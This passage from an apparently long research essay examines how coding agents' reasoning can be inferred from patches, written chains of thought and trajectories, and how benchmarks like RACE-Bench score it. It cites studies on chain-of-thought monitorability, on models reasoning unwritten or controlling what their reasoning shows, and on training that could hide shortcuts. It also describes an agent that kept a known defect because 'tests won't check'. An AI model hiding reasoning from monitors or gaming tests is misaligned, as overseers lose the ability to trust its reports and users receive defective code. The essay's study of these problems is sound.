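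| Specific tasks | functions it added, changed or deleted | the purpose of each | designs it considered, code it wrote and removed |
| Task steps | nothing directly | the steps, their types and their order | abandoned hypotheses, order of discovery, confidence |

The patch sometimes contains clues about what the agent read. The import line in agent A's patch shows that the agent knew about `is_missing` by the time it submitted. It probably found the function in `values.py`, although it could have copied the call from another file.

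The final patch doesn't show whether the agent considered a file that it left unchanged. Suppose agent A also opened `table.py`, considered filtering columns inside the Table class, and realised that this would change every other export. This is good reasoning about a relevant file, but it doesn't change the patch. The patch would also be the same whether the agent was sure of its solution or submitted a guess because its budget was running out.

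### Two routes to one patch

Suppose agents C and D both submit the patch above, character for character.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| First idea | look for the library's definition of "missing" | use `any(column)` |
| How it learned that zeros must stay | read `values.py` before writing any code | ran the visible test, which failed |
| Idea it rejected | filter inside the Table class | add a special case for zero |
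| Files it opened | `writer.py`, `values.py`, `table.py` | `writer.py`, the test file, `values.py` |
| Back-inferred steps | add the option; keep columns of zeros | add the option; keep columns of zeros |

Agent D's route is plausible in RACE-Bench because agents receive the fail-to-pass tests along with the request. GPT-5.5 judged that these tests cover the request fully or partly in 499 of the 528 tasks, so an agent can often correct a misunderstanding by running them. Back-inference gives C and D the same scores as agent A, but on a task whose tests had no column of zeros, C would probably still handle zeros correctly, while D would probably submit `any(column)`.

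This is an identification problem, meaning that the available data fit more than one explanation. Let r be the reasoning in a run, t the task (including the project's code and the visible tests) and p the patch. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible line of reasoning once the patch is known:

Pr(r | p, t) = Pr(p | r, t) · Pr(r | t) / Σᵣ′ Pr(p | r′, t) · Pr(r′ | t).

The first factor, Pr(p | r, t), is how often that reasoning leads to this patch. The second, Pr(r | t), is how common the reasoning is on such a task before anyone looks at the patch. The sum runs over every line of reasoning that could have produced the patch.

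Suppose that 8% of runs that plan like agent C produce this exact patch, that 4% of runs that use trial and error like agent D produce it, and that no other approach does. If the two approaches are equally common, the probability that the patch came from planning is 67%. If trial and error is four times as common, the probability is only 33%. Researchers can't tell from the patch which assumption is right. They could estimate how common each approach is from other runs by the same configuration, but only if they can read the reasoning in those runs.

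A more capable model cannot remove this limit. Write R, P and T for the reasoning, patch and task as quantities that vary from run to run, and let D be any description computed from the patch and the task. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, then states that

I(R; D | T) ≤ I(R; P | T),

where I(R; D | T) measures how much the description reveals about the reasoning when the task is already known. Agents C and D have the same task and the same patch, so no description computed from these can tell them apart. If a model described the two runs differently, the difference would come from random variation in its output.

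The inequality means that a description of a patch can't reveal more than the patch itself, which may still reveal a lot. This limit applies in full to an agent whose record contains only a patch, but not to RACE-Bench's full account, which also includes a summary of what the agent wrote during the run.

A convincing explanation of a patch is also easy to produce afterwards. *SWE-Fixer* (2025), a project that trains open models to fix bugs, gives a model both the request and the correct code changes. It then prompts the model to write a clear and logical reasoning process that leads to those changes, which includes analysing the request, dividing it into sub-tasks, and locating and explaining each edit. The result has much the same parts as a RACE-Bench account, even though the model did not have to find the solution.

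*MCTS-Refined CoT* (2025) uses the final patch to filter reasoning sampled for training data. It keeps a line of reasoning only if the resulting patch matches the developers' patch exactly, ignoring comments and whitespace. Planning and trial and error would both pass that check if they produced the matching patch.

### Measuring inferred intent against a known answer

Researchers who generate commit messages, the short notes developers attach to code changes, have a similar problem. *Automatically Generating Commit Messages from Diffs using Neural Machine Translation* (2017) distinguished summarising what changed from explaining why, and noted that earlier work had covered only what changed. Later studies give some idea of how much of the "why" a model can recover from code.

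In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) annotated the documents linked to 63 code changes in five Java projects. They looked for nine kinds of reason, including the goal of the change, the need behind it and the alternatives developers had considered. They did not annotate where the change was or what it modified, because the version history already records both.

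| | Changes with this in the commit message | Changes with this in any linked document |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 60 | 61 |
| Need | 10 | 34 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 9 |

The alternatives appeared only in issue reports, pull requests and code reviews. In one change to the networking library OkHttp, the developers wrote in the commit message that they were dropping support for a protocol. They mentioned a concurrency bug in Android in a code comment, but recorded the workarounds they had considered only in an issue report. These counts measure what people wrote down, not what a model could infer. Still, if a rejected option appears in neither the code nor the commit message, a model has little to infer it from.

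A description can also match the developer's words but miss the reason for the change. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Apache Isis project. A model given only the code change wrote that a library had been updated from version 3.18.1 to 3.19.0. The developer's message was similar and mentioned only the new version, but the linked issue report was about a memory leak. When a conventional search tool used the model's message to look for the change that fixed the leak, it ranked that change 249th.

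*LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (Ren, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on changes from Apache projects. Including the issue text along with the code brought the models' commit messages closer to the developers', by 9% to 31% on average depending on the measure. In RACE-Bench's back-inference, DeepSeek also reads the feature request, which provides information about what the user wanted and can make the stated purposes more accurate. But every agent on a task gets the same request, so it provides no information about how a particular agent reasoned.

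Models also make mistakes when the answer is only a broad label. In *CommitSuite* (2026), four models sorted commits into ten categories with 56% to 64% accuracy. Extra information about changes to the code's structure helped only one of them. These were older models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, so current ones may do better.

In *What Were You Thinking?*, Robredo, Esposito and colleagues (2025) had small models read code changes and commit messages and infer why developers had refactored the code (reorganised it without changing its behavior). In a sample of 198 comparisons, about half of the inferred motives matched a motive developers had given in an earlier survey. The models tended to cite local benefits such as readability, while the developers also cited future needs and the design of the whole system. The comparisons paired motives for the same type of refactoring, not necessarily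 for the same commit, so some mismatches may just mean that two developers had different reasons.

Agreement between inferred and stated motives varied a lot by type of change. They agreed in eight of nine comparisons when a developer had moved identical methods into a shared parent class, but in only six of 34 when a method had moved to another class. Removing duplication is an obvious reason for the first kind of change, while the second could have many reasons. Similarly, *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* (2022) found that developers sometimes leave out the reason because the change itself explains it. Back-inference should work best on changes that explain themselves in this way. In `tablekit`, the purpose of adding `drop_empty` is clear from the code, but the reason for putting the check in `writer.py` is not.

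Researchers at Meta have been cautious about inferring intent from code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) calls computing the intention behind a code change "inherently problematic" and recommends drawing on titles, discussions and task descriptions. In *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), Maddila, Rashik and colleagues went further and withheld the code "to avoid circular reasoning" when they had a model predict the intent behind 121 AI-written changes. The model used sources such as the developer's conversation with the agent, the title and linked documents. Measured against a researcher's hand annotations, its predictions had a precision and recall of about 0.88 each. This result doesn't support inferring an agent's intent from its patch, because the model never saw the patch and the annotated intent was the developer's.

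Their next step would be useful for RACE-Bench, though. A second model summarised the code change without seeing the conversation, and a third compared the summary with the predicted intent to find where the agent had departed from that intent. The model rated the departure on a five-level scale and matched the human annotators on 64% of 118 changes. Most of its errors were off by one level.

The same method could compare an agent's written plan with its patch. If an agent wrote that zeros must stay and then used `any(column)`, a reader could see the contradiction by comparing separate accounts of the plan and the patch. RACE-Bench merges what the agent wrote with what it changed before scoring, so the agent could get credit for the plan without anyone noticing that the patch contradicts it.

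### How much of the score is patch similarity

RACE-Bench derives the reference files, tasks and steps from the gold patch, and it applies the same procedure to the agent's patch. If an agent's record contains nothing else, its score for these three modules is

score = s(g(agent's patch), g(gold patch)),

where g is back-inference and s is the set of matching rules. The agent's reasoning does not appear in this formula. The score measures how similar the two patches are after both have been reduced to files, functions and steps.

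For agents that write out some of their reasoning, the score combines that written record with the patch, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much each contributes. Their averages allow a rough estimate for TraeAgent. In 111 of its runs the patch didn't apply, so RACE-Bench could use only the written record.

| TraeAgent, failed runs | Patch did not apply (111 runs) | Patch applied but failed a test (139 runs) |
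|---|---|---|
| File recall | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Task recall | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Step recall | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The first column can be calculated from the published averages for all failed runs and for failed runs with a usable patch. Recall is far lower in runs without a usable patch, which suggests that much of it comes from back-inference. But some of these runs hung partway through, so the agent may have had less to write about. AutoCodeRover's recall for steps is about 0.33 in both groups, though only 20 of its patches failed to apply. Scoring the same runs with and without the patch would clearly show how much recall depends on back-inference.

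Similarity to the gold patch, the one the developers wrote, also predicts success without any information about reasoning. Ugare and Chandra took 200 patches from one agent, half of them correct, and measured how closely the text of each matched the gold patch. Classifying patches with similarity above 0.4 as correct and the rest as incorrect was right 73% of the time. They chose the threshold that worked best on these same patches, so accuracy on new ones would probably be lower. Liu and colleagues found that recall is higher in successful runs, but this could be largely because successful patches look more like the gold patch. To show that recall measures something more, researchers would need to find that it predicts success among patches that are equally similar to the gold patch.

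The goal score is a partial check because the patch doesn't affect it. It hardly differs between successful and failed runs, but every agent averages above 9 out of 10 in both groups, so successful runs have little room to score higher.

File recall is linked to success partly by definition, because a file counts as necessary only if the gold patch fails without it. Suppose an agent reproduces the gold patch for `tablekit` but leaves out `columns.py`. Its file recall is 1/2, and it will fail, because the same patch already failed when `columns.py` was tested for necessity. An agent that designs its patch differently can avoid this failure, as agent A did. But more than 90% of successful runs cover all the relevant files, so most solutions seem to resemble the gold patch at the file level.

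### Using the scores to find a weakness

The scores can still show where a patch falls short of an accepted solution, which the resolved rate cannot. Low file recall means the agent left necessary files unchanged. High file recall with low task recall means it edited the right files but missed some of the functions. Both diagnoses hold even if the scores don't measure the agent's reasoning.

Liu and colleagues tested this use when they added the file-listing stage to TraeAgent. In the failed runs they read, the agent had started editing too early. When its first edit caused an error, it followed the error message and debugged locally instead of searching for other files it needed to change.

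With the added stage, the agent found every necessary file in three of the 16 chosen failures, up from none, and solved four. So at least one new solution passed without changing every file the reference lists as necessary. The agent also failed some tasks it had solved before.

The trial had no control group. Rerunning the original agent on 16 of its failures might also have produced a few successes, since agents can act differently from run to run, even at the settings Liu and colleagues used to reduce randomness. They present the trial as a test of whether the scores can identify a fixable problem, not as a demonstration of an improved agent, and the result is modest evidence that the scores can.

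The scores showed that TraeAgent missed files, and reading the runs explained why. File recall would have been just as low if TraeAgent had opened those files and wrongly decided that they didn't matter. In that case, adding a stage to help the agent find more files would probably have helped little.

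## What written reasoning shows that the patch does not

A defect in a patch usually has several possible explanations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, looked for the explanation in agents' native chains of thought. They checked the agents' statements about each task against the project's code, then tested whether correcting a false statement led the agent to repair its patch.

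### Checking an agent's claims

Wang and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent with two DeepSeek and two Qwen models, all open-weight, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long and complex coding tasks. The 400 runs contain 28,001 steps, each recorded with its full chain of thought. They chose tasks on which all four models ended normally and submitted a patch, so their results don't cover runs that crashed or never finished.

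They define a claim as a statement about the task that someone could judge true or false without looking at the agent's edits. The evidence can come from the request, the original code or a library's documentation. In the `tablekit` example, "Zeros are data" is a claim. "Find that and reuse it" is an intention, so it doesn't count. "My helper now keeps zeros" doesn't count either, because its truth depends on what the agent wrote.

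GPT-5.6 Luna extracted the claims from each step, copied a supporting quote for each one, and sorted them into four types.

| Type of claim | Example for `tablekit` | Share of claims | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the existing code behaves | "`write_csv` goes through the columns one by one" | 43.9% | 13.5% |
| Where the code falls short | "`write_csv` has no way to skip a column" | 2.3% | at least 10.2% |
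| What the task requires | "A column of zeros must stay" | 31.9% | 5.5% |
| What a fix would achieve | "`any(column)` keeps every column with data" | 22.0% | 14.7% |

The quotes behind these claims made up only 18.5% of the tokens in the chains of thought. Most of the remaining text was about planning edits, navigating the project or tracking progress. Even so, the average run contained 191 claims.

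A second agent, also running on GPT-5.6 Luna, judged each claim. It could read and run the original code and consult library documentation, but it could not see the coding agent's patch, the gold patch or the test results. For a claim about a fix, it looked for a counterexample, such as a column of zeros, which would refute the last claim in the table.

The judging agent refuted 11.2% of the claims, supported 81.8% and left the rest undecided. Two of the researchers checked 896 of the refuted claims and confirmed 86.3% of the refutations. Adjusting for the refutations they didn't confirm gives an error rate of 9.6%. The true rate is probably higher, because this figure excludes false claims the judging agent missed, which nobody counted.

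Only 11.3% of the confirmed errors referred to a wrong or nonexistent function, file or other object. More than half referred to the right object but described its behavior incorrectly, so looking up the name would not have exposed the mistake.

Claims about requirements were the most reliable. Liu and colleagues also concluded that agents understand what users want and struggle later, but an agent can make many correct claims about requirements just by restating the request. Claims about how existing code behaves were the most common type and had one of the two highest error rates, but RACE-Bench has no module for them.

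### From a false claim to a defect

The patch failed in 188 of the 400 runs. For each of these, a researcher wrote an edit that made the patch pass every test and meet the requirements, then read the whole chain of thought for false claims that could explain the defects. A false claim counted as "key" if correcting it would have given the agent a chance to avoid a defect. There were 182 key claims in 127 of the 188 failed runs (67.6%). About 38% of them were about existing code, 34% about requirements and 27% about fixes.

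One example came from a task on the forum software NodeBB, where the agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote, "Should system tags be case-sensitive? Probably exact." But NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`. A careful reader could find this bug from the patch alone, but the chain of thought also shows that the agent had considered the question and guessed.

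To test the link between claims and defects, Wang and colleagues replayed each of these runs to just before submission. They then added a message correcting one key claim and asked the agent to revise its patch. The agent fixed the defect linked to that claim in 162 of 182 replays (89.0%). The revisions changed a median of 13 lines, compared with 101 in the original patches.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the false claims caused the defects, but the replays don't fully establish this. A message explaining how NodeBB stores tags also reveals what is wrong with the agent's patch, so the agent might make the same repair even if the false claim had never influenced its code. Correcting the claim where it first appeared would be a more direct test. Wang and colleagues decided against this because the rest of the run could then change so much that the two patches would be hard to compare. The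 replays do show that the key claims identify defects precisely enough for the agent to repair them.

Fixing a defect often wasn't enough to pass the tests. Correcting one key claim resolved the task in 21 of the 182 replays, and correcting all of a run's key claims at once resolved 22 of the 188 failed runs. Some patches had other defects, and some tests didn't cover the corrected behavior. The experiment also had no control group of agents given only a general request to check their work, so some of the 22 runs might have succeeded without the corrections.

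In the other 61 failed runs, the researchers found no key claim. Some of these runs had defects that arose during editing. In one run on the Open Library project, DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly listed `solr_update` among the functions to move to a new file. It deleted the function from the old file but never added it to the new one, a mistake that is visible in the patch but not in the written plan.

### Most false claims do no harm

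False claims also appeared in 205 of the 212 successful runs (96.7%). The two runs with the most, 128 each, both resolved their tasks.

Sometimes the agent discovers its mistake. Qwen3.8 assumed that the Qt library treats versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, and corrected itself when its check failed. In other cases, the patch doesn't depend on the false claim. For example, an agent may be wrong about how an existing feature works but still add a new feature that works correctly. Even in the failed runs, only about one false claim in 26 was a key claim.

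The number of false claims is a poor measure of reasoning quality. Failed runs averaged 25.2 false claims and successful runs 17.9, mainly because failed runs contained more claims overall. For each model, the share of claims that were false was only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points higher in failed runs. On the 38 tasks that some models solved and others didn't, this difference averaged 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.0.

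Ranking the models by their false claims would put the weaker model first in both families.

| | Resolved rate | Change in length of reasoning | Change in number of claims | Change in false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 → V4.1-Flash | 43% → 64% | 3.8 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Qwen3.6 → Qwen3.8 | 44% → 61% | 3.6 times | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |

Using the share of false claims instead would not solve the problem. This share fell from 13.3% to 10.1% between the DeepSeek models but rose from 9.8% to 12.0% between the Qwen models. Qwen3.8 made many more claims about existing code than Qwen3.6, a type of claim that is often wrong. Even with Qwen3.6's error rate for each type of claim, Qwen3.8's share would have risen to 11.7%. Comparing error rates within each type would avoid most of this distortion.

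Written reasoning can also reveal defects in patches that pass the tests. In a task on the qutebrowser project, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash added a method to JavaScript arrays in a way that made the method appear when a script looped over an array. It left this side effect in place because, it wrote, "tests won't check". The tests did not check for it, and the run counts as resolved.

Wang and colleagues excluded commercial models because these typically hide their native chain of thought. Their findings therefore come from two open-weight families in one framework, and the false-claim rates of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could be quite different. Extrapolating is risky because the error rate fell between model generations in one family and rose in the other. Anthropic and OpenAI could repeat the study on their own models, but outside researchers have less complete records.

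### Rebuilding the reasoning from the whole trajectory

Besides reading the stated reasoning or only the patch, one can reconstruct the reasoning from everything the agent did. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this with a system called RETRACE in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*. They designed it to catch faulty patches before submission, not to compare agents.

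Suppose an agent working on `tablekit` notes that zeros must stay but then uses `any(column)`. RETRACE would proceed as follows:

1. A model reads the request and the trajectory, but not the patch. It reconstructs φ = (E, r, s), where E is the evidence the agent relied on, r is the chain of reasoning from the request to the repair, and s is the intended repair. Here, s is to drop empty columns and keep columns of zeros.
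2. The model reads the patch and the trajectory, this time with the request removed. It describes the problem that the patch appears to solve. The result might be "leave out columns that are empty or contain only zeros".
3. It compares this description with the request and rates the match as same, partial or different. This one is partial.
4. It checks the patch against the intended repair and decides whether the agent should submit, revise the patch, revisit its reasoning, or do both. Here the plan was right and the code departed from it, so the agent should revise the patch.

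RACE-Bench's back-inference lacks two of these safeguards. DeepSeek reads the request while describing the agent's code, so its description could include a purpose that the code doesn't achieve. RACE-Bench also merges the agent's plan with its patch before scoring, while RETRACE keeps them separate and looks for contradictions.

The trajectory can also distinguish agents C and D, which submitted identical patches in the earlier example. RETRACE's account of C would cite the rule in `values.py`, and its account of D would probably cite the failed test. But RETRACE leaves out abandoned ideas, so its account of D might omit the first attempt with `any(column)`. It also looks for a logically connected chain, which could make a disorganised run seem more orderly than it was.

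Li and colleagues compared RETRACE with the agent alone and with Self-Refine, in which the model reviews its patch against the request and revises it.

| Resolved rate | Agent alone | Self-Refine | RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini (500 tasks) | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 (500 tasks) | 75.8% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini (120 tasks) | 37.5% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
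| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 (120 tasks) | 62.5% | 64.2% | 70.0% |

With mini-SWE-agent, ordinary review slightly lowered the resolved rate, so RETRACE's gains there probably don't come from extra effort alone. The evidence is weaker for OpenHands with GPT-5 mini, where Self-Refine achieved most of the same improvement and RETRACE resolved four more tasks. Each configuration ran only once.

In a separate test on 120 tasks, mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini resolved 60 on its own. It resolved 68 with either the forward reconstruction (step 1) or the backward one (step 2) added, but each version solved six tasks that the other missed. The full system resolved 73. This is some evidence that an agent's reasoning and its patch reveal different errors, although the full system's five-task lead over either version could be chance.

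OpenAI hosts GPT-5 mini, so the model's raw chain of thought was unavailable. RETRACE must have relied on the actions, the responses and any thoughts the framework requested, yet it raised the resolved rate by seven points. That makes it promising for agents with hidden reasoning. But a better resolved rate doesn't show that the reconstructed reasoning is accurate, and Li and colleagues say they do not claim that their diagnosis recovers the true cause of a failure. Researchers could test accuracy by hiding an open-weight model's chain of thought, running the reconstruction, and comparing the result with the original.

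### Do agents act on what they write?

Both methods work best if agents' stated reasoning matches their behavior. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, which labelled pairs of neighbouring items in 120 runs, checked whether thoughts matched the actions that followed them. If an agent plans to run the relevant tests but runs unrelated ones, the thought and action are misaligned. The study also recorded whether agents misread the results of their actions and whether each result influenced the next action.

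| | RepairAgent | OpenHands | AutoCodeRover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought and action misaligned, successful runs | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Thought and action misaligned, failed runs | 1.4% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Result misread in the next thought, successful runs | 4.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Result misread in the next thought, failed runs | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Result had no influence on the next action, successful runs | 0.9% | 2.7% | 21.7% |
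| Result had no influence on the next action, failed runs | 6.5% | 5.3% | 27.2% |

Misalignment was rare but more common in failed runs, and it can waste many iterations. RepairAgent once found a plausible fix, tried to refine it, and submitted an empty fix instead. The run then continued to iteration 38, although the correct patch had been available at iteration 6.

At least one misalignment appeared in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and one of its ten successful runs. Part of this gap comes from run length, since the failed runs averaged 40 iterations and the successful ones 22. With only ten successful runs, the percentages for them are also imprecise.

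The high agreement is only partly reassuring, because a framework thought usually announces the next command. "I need to inspect usages of `is_missing`" followed by a search for `is_missing` counts as aligned, and it would still count if the agent had a different reason for searching. The comparisons also cover only neighbouring items. In the Open Library run, the thought about moving `solr_update` and the edit that deleted it could each have looked reasonable, even though the final patch didn't carry out the plan.

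The agents in this study used older models, including GPT-3.5 for RepairAgent, so the rates may not hold for current models. The method works on any log with framework thoughts, and it needs no gold patch.

### How complete and accurate is the written reasoning?

So far, the written reasoning has been the standard for judging what the patch leaves out. This works only if the text reflects the reasoning that led to the agent's actions, a property researchers call faithfulness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought may not faithfully describe what the model computed.

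There is good evidence that written reasoning is informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* tested how well a reader of a model's output could detect particular properties of its behavior. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than reading only the actions and final output. Detection also tended to work better for models that thought for longer. But text can help a reader predict behavior without containing all the reasoning behind that behavior.

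Recent models can do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this with maths problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take up to about six minutes. In AISI's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

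The result comes from maths problems, but it suggests that a capable coding agent could leave much of its reasoning unwritten. A programmer might need only a few seconds to see that `any(column)` drops zeros. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of maths without writing it out could probably notice this without mentioning it. A scorer would then record a missing step for an agent that had handled the problem correctly, even if the scorer could read its full chain of thought.

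OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models' ability to reason without written text improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity, which means better text prediction, after initial training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Better prediction is a central aim of initial training, so OpenAI expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

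This complicates comparisons between strong and weak models. Even if two agents both expose their full text, the stronger one may need to write down less of its reasoning. Its text won't necessarily be shorter. Wang and colleagues' newer models wrote much more than their predecessors, so length isn't a measure of how much a model left out. A rough check would be to run each model with thinking turned off. If it still solved most of the tasks, its chain of thought would be a less reliable guide to how it solved them.

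OpenAI also measured how well models can control what appears in their chain of thought, and found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. In AISI's tests, recent models told to leave certain content out of their reasoning complied more often than earlier ones, though they still struggled when the text ran to tens of thousands of words. A framework's instructions could therefore affect the native chain of thought as well as the short thoughts the framework requests. OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

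Training could also change what a model reports about its own behavior. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might stop taking shortcuts, or it might only stop mentioning them. A study that counted mentions of shortcuts would find the same improvement either way.

Such a penalty could remove remarks like "tests won't check" in the qutebrowser run. The defect would remain in the patch, but a reader would lose the explanation for it. If one developer had trained on reasoning text in this way and another hadn't, their agents could take shortcuts equally often but admit to them at different rates.

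Training can also make the text more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for containing information about the model's eventual output. This training made the reasoning more consistent with the output in every setting they tested. An agent trained like this might get higher recall because its text described its plan more fully, even if the plan was no better.

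### What a summary might lose

Provider summaries add another possible source of error, because a model has to decide what to keep. In Wang and colleagues' data, steps that contained any claims had 6.7 on average, so a one-sentence summary would have to omit most of them. Most of these omissions wouldn't matter for diagnosis, since few claims affect the outcome. But a summary that kept one claim in ten regardless of importance would omit any given key claim 90% of the time.

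A good summariser would favour important claims, but a provider's summariser may not be able to identify them because it usually works during the run. The researchers identified key claims only after working out how to repair the patch. In the NodeBB example, a brief aside about upper and lower case led to a security hole. A summary such as "Deciding how to match reserved tags" would describe the step accurately but omit the mistake. One such as "System tags are case-sensitive" would include the false claim but omit the word "probably", which showed that the agent was unsure.

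Researchers could measure this loss with the runs that Wang and colleagues collected. They could have a model summarise each step, extract the claims again, and count how many of the 182 key claims remained. They could also check whether the summaries added claims that weren't in the original text. The result would depend on the summarising model and its prompt, so it would only approximate what Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's summaries lose. Each company could measure its own summaries' loss directly, because it has both the original reasoning and the summaries.

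## Comparing agents when some reasoning is missing

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that agents expose their reasoning in different ways, which may make a comparison unfair, so they sort every agent's reasoning into the same five modules. This gives the records a common structure but can't restore text that a provider withheld.

Rewriting agents' records in a shared format removes some of the differences between them. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained on records of coding runs. With one text encoder, a classifier identified the framework from the raw records with 96% balanced accuracy, which weights every framework equally. After the researchers rewrote the records to fit a rubric for each task, with sections such as localization and verification, this fell to 29%. Accuracy at telling correct runs from incorrect ones hardly changed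 (82% before, 84% after). Rewriting therefore seems to remove a framework's style and keep much of the substance. But if a `tablekit` agent's record is missing the reasoning that led it to conclude that zeros must stay, the rewritten record will be missing it too.

### When missing data can be ignored

The statistician Donald Rubin drew the standard distinction between kinds of missing data in the 1970s. Let Y be the score a run would get with a complete record, let M be 1 if that score is missing, and let X be what is known about every run, such as the task and the configuration. The scores are missing at random if

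Pr(M = 1 | Y, X) = Pr(M = 1 | X).

Among runs with the same X, a low score is then no more likely to be missing than a high one, so researchers can estimate the missing scores from the observed ones. If the equation does not hold, the data are missing not at random, and the observed scores give biased estimates of the missing ones.

Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the assumption is rarely credible when researchers only observe a population. The clear exception is an ideal randomised experiment, in which the researchers determine what is missing.

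In agent records, whether reasoning is missing is probably related to the score. Some reasoning is missing because a run hung, and runs may hang more often when the agent is confused. Some is missing because the task was easy, since Gemini can return an empty summary and Claude Fable 5.2 can skip thinking on simple requests.

When a provider hides all its models' reasoning, the equation can hold for a single configuration, because every run's text is missing whatever its score. But there are no observed runs of that configuration to learn from. Substituting scores from open-weight models would assume that hosted models reason equally well.

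The judges' verdicts can be missing too. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had four models judge patches from 35 configurations of mini-SWE-agent on 250 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 7,653 of the 8,750 patches. Li sent the requests in random order so that an outage would affect all agents and tasks about equally. But the first 15 failures of another judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, clustered on nine tasks, and seven of those failures remained after repeated attempts. Li based the main results on the patches that the other three judges had all assessed, and checked these results by excluding the nine tasks for every agent.

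### Prompts change how much reasoning is visible

In *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched 7,955 runs for code reasoning, which they define as an agent reasoning about how code will behave before it takes any action. For example, an agent might work out what `any(column)` returns for a column of zeros. They found code reasoning in 67% of runs, across 14 configurations in six frameworks.

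The frequency of code reasoning varied widely between frameworks. ExpeRepair prompts the model for an explicit analysis at every stage, and all of its runs contained code reasoning. Mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands prompt for reasoning once, in the system prompt, and it appeared less consistently in their runs. The counts also depended on the model provider. Liu, Kim and colleagues read reasoning tokens where a model made them available, but OpenAI's models did not, so code reasoning in agents using those models could be counted only if it appeared in their visible thoughts.

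Visible code reasoning was also more common on harder tasks, appearing in 63.9% of runs on easy tasks, 67.6% on medium ones and 70.5% on difficult ones. Agents resolved 69.8% of tasks when it was visible and 50.8% when it wasn't. Some of this gap may come from mixing configurations that differ in both ability and how much reasoning they show. Whatever the cause, dropping every run without visible reasoning would leave a more successful set of runs.

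The search could also miss reasoning. Three people checked 60 runs in which the search had found no code reasoning, and in seven of those runs at least two of them found some.

Asking every agent to write more can change how well it works, so it is not a neutral way to fill in missing reasoning. Liu, Kim and colleagues built a framework called DeskCheck that requires code reasoning while the agent locates the problem, writes the patch, checks it against the request and tests it. On 731 tasks, it raised mini-SWE-agent's resolved rate from 54.7% to 65.3% with MiniMax-M3 and from 53.1% to 59.4% with GPT-5.6 Luna. On a sample of 100 tasks with MiniMax-M3, a version with the same stages but no explicit code reasoning resolved 53%, the same as mini-SWE-agent, while the full version resolved 68%. Prompting an agent to explain itself in effect creates a new configuration, whose record may not show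 how the original one reasoned.

### Recalculating RACE-Bench's file recall

RACE-Bench can use a patch only if it applies, so part of the reasoning is missing for 111 of TraeAgent's 528 runs, 20 of AutoCodeRover's and 22 of mini-SWE-agent's. The table shows the average file recall for each group of runs. The figures for patches that did not apply are calculated from the published averages.

| File recall (number of runs) | AutoCodeRover | TraeAgent | mini-SWE-agent |
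|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 0.961 (152) | 0.955 (278) | 0.954 (370) |
| Patch applied but failed | 0.814 (356) | 0.640 (139) | 0.747 (136) |
| Patch did not apply | 0.38 (20) | 0.36 (111) | 0.67 (22) |
| All runs, as published | 0.840 | 0.746 | 0.890 |
| All runs whose patch applied | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.898 |

The last row is an average weighted by the number of runs. For TraeAgent, it is

(278 × 0.955 + 139 × 0.640) / 417 = 0.850.

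Over all runs, AutoCodeRover leads TraeAgent by 0.094. Over runs whose patch applied, it leads by only 0.008. Most of the published gap therefore comes from runs in which TraeAgent's account is incomplete. (Mini-SWE-agent's published average is about 0.001 higher than its groups imply, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

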